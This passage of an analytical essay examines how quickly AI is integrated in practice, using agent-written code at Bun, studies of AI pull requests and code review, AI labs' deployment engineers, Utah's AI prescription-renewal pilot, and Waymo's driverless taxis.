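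The 11 days also don't include the work done after the merge. Claude Code adopted the port on June 17, about five weeks after the merge. When Sumner published his account on July 8, 55 days after the merge, other users could get the port only as a test version. By then the team had run 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the port had introduced. If a port made by hand in a year had needed the same 55 days of checking, it would have taken 420 days, against 66 for the agents. Counted that way, the agents made the whole job about 6 times faster, compared with 33 times for the translation alone. The figure of 6 is, if anything, too high, because the full release was still to come, although some of the 55 days went on optional improvements.

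### Why an old banking system is harder

Many banks and public agencies still manage accounts, pensions and benefits with programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. There is no obvious reason why agents that can translate Zig into Rust could not translate COBOL into a newer language. But a bank with the translated code would still lack most of what Sumner had.

A system that several generations of programmers have patched would probably have no equivalent of Bun's tests. Its code may be the only complete record of the rules, and nobody may know which oddities are mistakes and which exist because of a court ruling or a promise to one group of customers. The Bun port had a small version of this problem. The old code ignored a stray last byte in certain text files, but the Rust version crashed on it until the team went back to ignoring it. In a pension system, the equivalent might be a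 rounding rule that affects what people are paid, and finding out whether to keep it means asking people, some of whom have retired. Sumner had started Bun only five years earlier and could answer such questions himself.

Data is another difficulty. Bun's users keep their own files, so the team only had to replace a program. A bank has to move millions of live accounts, including records that staff entered decades ago in fields meant for something else. Agents could quickly write the conversion code and flag odd records. But once customers have started making payments on the new system, going back to the old one is much harder than reinstalling an earlier version of Bun.

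This is why a careful bank would run both systems side by side on the same transactions and compare the results. Parallel running can catch errors that tests miss. In the Bun port, the agents had left in a provisional number that cut how many file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test passed, and then real projects hit the limit. A bank can save some of this time by replaying old transactions at high speed, but a replay contains only situations that have already happened. If the bank's auditors want to see the new system run through a full financial year, faster translation won't shorten that year. A project with one year of translation and one of parallel running would shrink from 24 months to a little over 12.

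Someone then has to accept the result, which no single engineer at a bank can do. The finance department, the auditors and the regulator would each want evidence. AI could assemble it in days, but the people responsible would still have to decide whether it was enough. Of the work after translation, AI seems able to shorten the search for hidden rules the most and the sign-off the least, with data migration and parallel running in between.

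### More code than people can review

Most companies have more constraints than Bun's team but fewer than a bank. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

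The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI at different times, the study could compare the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Across the whole company, the monthly average rose over ten months from 21.2 pull requests per active developer to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing as that developer used it more.

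It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. The main estimate from He and colleagues is a gain of 1.46 times, after removing the effects of anything that affected all developers in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The estimates are also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The added work seems to have been real, at least in the sense that the typical pull request got larger and developers worked only about one more day a month.

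By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
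| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on an AI's approval alone. It therefore kept up partly by no longer requiring human review of every change, which it could decide on its own because no law requires a person to review changes to customer-support software. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, reversals are a coarse measure and would miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years.

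Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories that the company had created since 2022. In older ones it raised output by 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. The oldest code in the study was a 2012 system written in a language that is still popular, and AI would probably help a good deal less with a bank's COBOL code.

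A company can also produce more code without producing much more that anybody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and records of their AI use to compare AI users with similar developers who did not use it. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that they direct step by step, and by 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. That last result reflects customers' limited time for apps more than it reflects developers' work.

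Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI effort and human effort, which means that if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each unit of human effort. A standard economic formula gives a feel for how tight that is. Let $A$ be AI effort and $H$ human effort, and suppose, purely for illustration, that they matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

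$$Y = \left(\frac{A^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $A$ and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays there, raising $A$ by 180% raises output by 24%, and raising it without limit raises output by 26%. The equal weights are invented, so the closeness to the measured 30% may be luck. But with human effort fixed, output has a ceiling for any elasticity of substitution below 1. This is similar to, but less strict than, the limit on how much a delay can be shortened when part of it takes a fixed amount of time.

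Neither study observed who connected the agents to a company's systems or who decided where to use them. The study by He and colleagues comes closer because it followed one organisation as it changed, but it measured how fast code was written and approved. The study by Demirer and colleagues covers far more developers but almost nothing that happens inside a firm.

### What companies report about agents and profit

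Most of the evidence on companies outside the software business comes from surveys. In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies around the world (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

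Although 80% of respondents said that AI made them personally more productive, only 37% attributed any of their company's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had.

Tinkoff and colleagues' explanation is that most companies put AI into existing procedures instead of redesigning them. Nearly three quarters of the "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of profit, had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. The explanation matches what happened when factories attached electric motors to old line shafts, and it may well be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. There were only 92 high performers, each respondent reported both the redesign and the profit, and a company that is doing well can more easily afford to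 reorganise. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganisation and has invested in OpenAI's deployment business (OpenAI, 2026).

Large companies, which can afford to hire integrators, are ahead of small ones in using agents, and the gap is growing. This suggests that agents still depend on people to integrate them. If agents could integrate themselves, companies with hardly any technical staff should gain the most from them and have little reason to lag. The gap doesn't settle the matter, though, because small companies may simply have fewer tasks worth handing to an agent.

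### The engineers whom AI laboratories send

AI laboratories are now paying people to do this work. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, in which it owns a majority, with more than $4 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 suitable staff. The company's "forward deployed engineers" work inside a client's organisation. In a typical job, according to OpenAI, they look for the places where AI would be most valuable, choose a few workflows with the client's managers, and then build and test a system that connects OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools, controls and procedures. In July the business agreed to buy a second firm, which brought it to hundreds of such engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

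Anthropic announced a similar company a week before OpenAI did, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) reported that it had about $1.5 billion in funding. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) says the clients will be mid-sized companies such as community banks and regional health systems, which "lack the in-house resources to build and run frontier deployments". Anthropic says that putting Claude into a company's core operations takes hands-on engineering and close familiarity with how the business runs. It gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers would meet with doctors and technicians to learn what takes up their time before building anything.

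By mid-November the two laboratories together had about 800 of these engineers, most of them hired within the past year. The financial magazine Barron's estimated the total from LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions because neither company publishes a number. The estimate appears in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers as faith in AI buildout wobbles*. Job openings for such engineers reached a record at both companies that month.

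The figure of 800 people is too small to show that AI cannot enter a company without human help. OpenAI counts more than a million businesses among its users, so even if all 800 worked for OpenAI, there would be fewer than one for every thousand businesses. Most customers use the products without help from a laboratory, hire a consultancy, or have their own staff do the work. The laboratories also have commercial reasons for sending engineers. An investment analyst quoted in Mint describes a race to make clients dependent before rival models become interchangeable, and a laboratory might embed engineers for that purpose even if its agents could manage alone. Still, companies that sell AI labour have a strong incentive to use it on their own largest bottleneck, and for now they are hiring people to do that work.

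### Missing ability or missing permission

One interpretation, close to Patel's, is that agents are not yet good enough to integrate themselves. The other, closer to Amodei's account of selling to large firms, is that companies lack permission and the will to reorganise. He and colleagues tested whether better models explained the growth in output at their company. They found jumps after three model releases, but they found an equally large jump when they tested an invented release in August 2025, a month in which no new model appeared. AI use was rising so steadily across the company that no release date stood out from the trend.

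The gain grew with each developer's own use of AI, which fits the idea that people need months to learn the tools and would support the second reading. The same pattern would also appear if productive developers simply used AI more. Some companies have the ability and permission to use AI but lack the money. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs were limiting their use of AI. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

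The two readings are also hard to separate, because people more readily permit work that they can check. Human reviewers are there because AI still makes mistakes, so the review queue is not purely a shortage of permission. The company stopped requiring human review of every change once automated checks seemed good enough. Sumner could decide in a day to accept a million lines because the tests had already done most of the checking. Where such tests exist and the owner of the code can approve the changes, agents can already do most of a large integration job. Most companies have few tests for anything except software. A better model would help them only partly, because it could write the tests but could not decide what the company wants to count as correct.

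The daily work of deployment engineers supports the same conclusion. A more capable agent could take over finding the right workflow and connecting the model to old databases, and the laboratories' hiring suggests that today's agents cannot do these jobs reliably. The first reading is right about that part of the work. But getting a client's managers to agree on which three workflows to change is slow even for a human expert who was invited by the client and has the support of the model's maker. Deployment engineers have both advantages, so they are a fair stand-in for the drop-in worker, at least one of human ability. If an engagement still takes them nine months, an equally skilled AI would save the weeks they spend reading and coding but would have to wait through the rest.

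## Prescriptions renewed by AI in Utah

American law lets software companies decide who reviews their code, but it allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so an AI needs legal permission to renew prescriptions. In January 2026 Utah announced that it had given conditional permission to Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot questions patients online. In October doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

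### How Utah waives a rule

Utah used a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which officials suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time and watch the results. The legislature created the sandbox in 2024, along with an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, though the office may extend it twice and may end it at any time for any reason.

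This kind of waiver is much narrower than a medical licence. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), in later agreements with three other health companies, Utah promised only not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct, and only for the service described. Federal law still applies in full, and patients keep their right to sue.

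Doctronic's agreement covers about 190 medicines for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine blood tests. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity. The state hoped that faster renewals would keep patients from running out of medication.

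### One renewal

Suppose that a man in rural Utah has used up the blood-pressure pills his doctor prescribed last year. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) and the state's own documents describe what happens next:

1. He opens Doctronic's website for Utah and proves who he is.
2. The system looks him up in a national pharmacy database to confirm that he has a valid prescription.
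3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in his health, and whether the pills still work.
4. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change the dose or start a new drug.
5. If his answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes him to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service. He can also ask for a doctor himself.

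The second step is the weakest because the pharmacy database lists only what pharmacies have dispensed, while a full health record also contains blood tests, blood-pressure readings and doctors' notes. If the man's kidneys have weakened since last year, his pills may no longer suit him, and the database won't show it. The database may also list a drug as active after a doctor has stopped it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this missing history is most useful in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats.

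An AI could read the full record in seconds if it had access. The office decided against requiring access, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and would find it hard to qualify. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason when they refuse. The office also notes in its memorandum that ordinary practice is often no more careful. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The comparison is fair, though the office admits that a local pharmacist can see the patient and may know them.

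### Withdrawing the doctors in stages

The state plans to reduce human review in three phases (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). In phase one, a licensed doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample.

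Phase one was originally due to cover 250 renewals in total. The state now requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines, as well as the office's approval, before that group can move to phase two. The length of phase one therefore depends on how many patients take each kind of drug. A group with 25 renewals a week would reach the threshold in 10 weeks. A group with one a week would need almost five years, but Utah law limits a pilot to three. More patients or a different rule would shorten phase one, but a more intelligent system would not.

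The Associated Press reported in July that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still reported that a doctor had to approve each one. Doctors' review therefore stayed in place for at least nine months after the announcement, and early coverage such as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which described renewals "without physician involvement", was premature. The state says the pilot runs from October 2025 to October 2026 and that any continuation requires a new decision.

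### The first five months

The state published its first results in May. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 100 requests, those percentages work out roughly as follows.

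| Doctronic's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor accepted it | 2 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was overcautious | 9 |

These numbers are encouraging for a new system, but they come from doctors who work for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and gives no count of cases. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had doubted, not the 66 that the first had accepted, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. The doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about.

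Utah has set a stricter agreement requirement for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines in a second pilot. The company must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short if the state calculates agreement the same way for both companies.

After about three months, the state reported that it had heard of no serious incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

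A few hundred renewals without serious harm can't rule out a substantial rate of harm. By a standard rule of thumb, if there is no serious harm in $n$ renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. For 250 renewals that is 1.2%, or one patient in 83. To be similarly confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 renewals without serious harm, and it would have to be sure of hearing about any harm that occurred. Doctors could speed this up by reviewing old cases, but they couldn't tell from a past case what would have happened to the patient if the AI had made a different decision.

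An independent evaluation could answer some of these doubts. The state had no plans for one when the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello criticised the pilot in March, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, now lists an independent evaluation as under way but reports no findings from it. The slides do report that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, a useful comparison if the independent evaluators confirm it.

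There was even less evidence before the launch. In 500 telehealth consultations, the company's system had made the same diagnosis as doctors 80% of the time. The company also told regulators that the system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Neither comparison tested prescription renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills first. The state responds that a sandbox exists to collect such data. That is reasonable in phase one, when a doctor can stop a bad renewal, but it won't be enough for later phases.

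### The board that nobody asked

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on April 20 asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

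The state refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were already receiving the usual standard of care. The board is only advisory and could not overrule the state. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect told members they had no say.

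Smith's main example was blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation, warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". The American College of Physicians objected to any plan to let AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Mello raised a different problem. Doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a check-up, and a quick online renewal removes that opportunity even if the renewal is correct.

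Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have an economic interest, but that doesn't make Smith wrong about ulcers. The state also acted on some of the medical objections. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and later listed the painkiller ingredient butalbital as removed too. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal and a visit to a doctor after about 90 days. These changes make the system safer by returning some of the work to people.

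The state also gave the board a larger role in later decisions. The board set up a working group that meets with the AI office about new proposals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health, which makes an AI app for acne, met with the board before the state approved its pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Skipping the board may have saved some time at the start, but the first pilot lost some legitimacy as a result, and the state had to build a consultation process while the pilot was running.

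### Who answers for a mistake

Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting AI renewals from the cap. It now says companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes AI. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor.

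That gives an injured patient somebody to sue, but in phases two and three the doctor's name will be on renewals that the AI issued under a protocol she approved, without her seeing them first. A court might have to decide whether she was negligent in approving the protocol or the software was at fault. Existing malpractice law offers limited guidance because it mostly deals with a doctor's decision about one patient.

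The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices including some software, could also intervene. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, but some experts think it is a device that needs the FDA's authorisation. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for it. In January the agency said that the matter was outside its purview, and in July a spokesperson said it had not authorised any AI chatbot but was committed to encouraging innovation. Utah cannot waive federal law, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

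### Integration with a small bypass

Doctronic mostly works within existing institutions. It renews prescriptions that human doctors wrote, checks them in an existing database, and sends them to ordinary pharmacies. The waiver lets it bypass only one step, the decision that the law reserves for a licensed prescriber. Because a doctor still approves every renewal, Utah has tested the integration for months but has barely begun to test the bypass.

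The AI already does much of the questioning and reasoning involved in renewing a prescription. It collects the patient's history, checks for drug interactions and drafts the decision. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that it is "still doing all the work". The state hopes to cut a wait of weeks to minutes. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the company's point of comparison is the average wait for a new patient's first appointment in large American cities, about 26 days. That comparison is right for someone without a doctor, but a patient who has one may only need to send a message and wait for the office to reply, and so would save less time.

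In October Utah extended the approach by announcing pilots with Nolla, which treats acne; August AI, which will renew medicines for chronic conditions; and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor physiotherapy. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Nolla's app goes further than Doctronic's because it scores a patient's acne from photographs and writes the first prescription. The state was willing to let the AI start treatment because mistakes would be less dangerous. It limited the app to eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least a tenth of prescriptions each month.

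Other states have been preparing to follow Utah. As of July, Texas and Wyoming were waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho had introduced bills to license AI medical services, but the Associated Press described no programme of AI renewals outside Utah. Even if another state starts one, Doctronic will have to get permission from each state separately, which is slow for software that could technically serve the whole country at once.

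### A sepsis alarm and a chatbot

Epic's sepsis tool entered medicine much more easily, because Epic already supplied many American hospitals with their records software, and a hospital could add the tool to a system its staff used every day. Epic had developed the tool on records from three health systems. Independent researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own hospital's patients and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021).

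The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. Wong and colleagues measured how often the tool gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, where 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure in Michigan was 63%. At the alert level the hospital used, the tool flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one flag in eight was correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since it caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

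The Michigan test was more demanding than anything Utah has yet published about Doctronic. Wong and colleagues checked the tool's predictions against what happened to the patients, whereas Utah's figures compare the AI with doctors' opinions, though the state plans to measure health outcomes in later phases. But the hospitals had adopted Epic's tool without waiting for independent results, while Utah at least put a doctor between the AI and the patient as it gathered its own results. A hospital's approval is a poor guide to whether anyone has tested an AI properly. Institutions can integrate an AI quickly when they trust its supplier, but they then adopt its errors too.

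Chatbots have spread with even less scrutiny. In an American Medical Association survey published in 2025, 66% of doctors said they used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. That figure includes note-taking software that employers buy, so it overstates how many doctors use chatbots on their own initiative. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. This is the company's own count, and it includes trivial questions. Utah's slides for the licensing board list OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' clinical questions, among the already available benefits of AI.

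Most of this is not a bypass in the strict sense, because a patient needs nobody's permission to ask about her symptoms, and a doctor may look things up wherever she likes unless her employer forbids it or she shares confidential records. The chatbot's answer can still change the treatment if the doctor trusts it or the patient stops taking a drug because of it. No regulator counts those cases or reviews the first 250. But a chatbot can't make a pharmacist hand over the blood-pressure pills it has told a patient to keep taking. She still needs a licensed prescriber or a programme like Utah's to get them.

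## Driverless taxis

Utah's pilot is too young to show how long a safety-critical AI takes to spread once it works, but driverless taxis have a longer record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small operation in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers.

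### From one city to fifteen

Waymo's weekly paid rides grew very fast for several years, then more slowly. The figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Mathews's *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (2024), and the private-company research firm Sacra. The last column shows growth since the previous row as a yearly rate.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Yearly growth since previous row |
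|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 6.3 times |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4.0 times |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | 2.4 times |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | at least 1.1 times |

The last row probably understates the growth, because "more than 500,000" is a minimum. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses exact counts from California's regulator to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Even growth of 50% a year would be far below the earlier rates. In February the company was aiming for a million rides a week during 2026, but by November it had not announced reaching that number.

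The number of cities Waymo serves has grown faster than its fleet. The company added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, for a total of 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and was in 15 by November. Its fleet had more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, according to Sherwood News, and about 4,000 in October 2026. By comparison, New York City alone has more than 13,000 yellow taxis.

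Replacing private cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin would take about 1.7 million Waymo cars, more than 400 times the company's present fleet. Judging by the mileage in the IIHS study, human drivers cover at least 55 billion miles a year on the ordinary streets of those cities. Waymo's Californian cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of a little over 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which works out to about 63,000 miles per car a year. Only 52% of those miles are driven with a rider aboard. The 1.7 million figure is rough and doesn't account for the much higher demand at rush hour.

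### What the cars still cannot do

Some of the delay is still due to the cars' driving ability. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides in all four cities where it offered them, because its cars had trouble with construction zones (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026)). It also recalled 3,791 vehicles over a fault in how they handled flooded roads. The recall followed an incident in which an empty car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway (Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*).

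Waymo issued a second recall in June after cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company returned to freeways at the end of July with new software. In November, California regulators ordered it off the state's highways after further incidents, and it stopped freeway driving everywhere (Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026)). The cars were also struggling with emergency vehicles, according to Anderson (2026) in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*.

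Most adults can read a ramp-closure sign, so a more capable AI would presumably remove this part of the delay. It would also need less help from remote staff, who assisted Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides.

Learning a new city now takes much less time than it used to. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months. In Nashville, Waymo began driving with nobody at the wheel in February and opened to the public in April. New vehicles still need their own tests, though. In July, Waymo was still running its new Hyundai cars with a specialist aboard (Waymo, 2026).

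### Cars, depots and a late train

Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and will use part of a $5 billion loan to get them, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

A shortage of cars does not seem to have limited Waymo's rides in California last summer. Between the second and third quarters, its mileage rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%, and most of the extra miles were driven without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause had left them badly spread out. If the first explanation is right, more cars would have meant more empty miles.

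Somebody also has to charge and clean driverless taxis. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft looks after Waymo's fleet, and in October it opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there. *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* (Sriram) quotes Lyft's finance chief as saying that driverless taxis will take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and a wider backlash against AI. In San Diego County, human drivers complain that Waymo's cars occupy public charging stations.

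Los Angeles International Airport provides the clearest example of a delay unrelated to driving. Waymo serves the surrounding city, but its taxis still can't take passengers to or from the terminals. The airport's operator said in 2025 that it would admit the taxis after completing its automated train, which is years late and will open in February 2027 at the earliest (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026)). The operator could change that rule at any time, but Waymo can't bypass it.

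### Arizona's declaration and California's permits

Arizona allowed driverless cars early because it required very little of the companies running them. Under an executive order that Governor Doug Ducey signed in March 2018, a company could run cars with nobody inside after declaring in writing that they met federal standards, could obey traffic laws and would stop safely if the system failed. The state did not have to test the cars or approve the company's evidence first. Two years later, Phoenix had the first driverless taxi service open to the public.

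In California, driverless taxis need approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and regular use. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. San Francisco therefore got a driverless service about two years after Phoenix, and the commission did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours until August 2023. Part of the delay may be due to San Francisco's streets, which are harder to drive on.

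A more recent decision better indicates how long the permit itself delays service. In mid-August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, including those around San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo opened in San Diego about two weeks later, on September 1, so the permit was probably the last thing it needed there. The same approval covered Sacramento, which still had no public service in early November. Some San Diego officials objected to the cars and asked the state for more say over where they run, because in California the state, not the city, makes the main decisions.

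New York has been slower than either state. When Waymo got permission to test in New York City in 2025, it had to keep a trained person behind the wheel, because state law is written for a human driver with a hand on the wheel. A driverless taxi service would need a change in the law, which no agency can make alone. Waymo also expected to open in Washington and Detroit during 2026, but neither was among its 15 cities in November. Claims Journal notes that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. A company can meet even strict rules by producing evidence, but it has to wait until someone has written them.

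### The crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough independent study of Waymo's safety. The IIHS researchers compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. A simple count of crashes would have been unfair to Waymo, because companies had to report incidents as small as a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

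Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles on the same kinds of street. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes.

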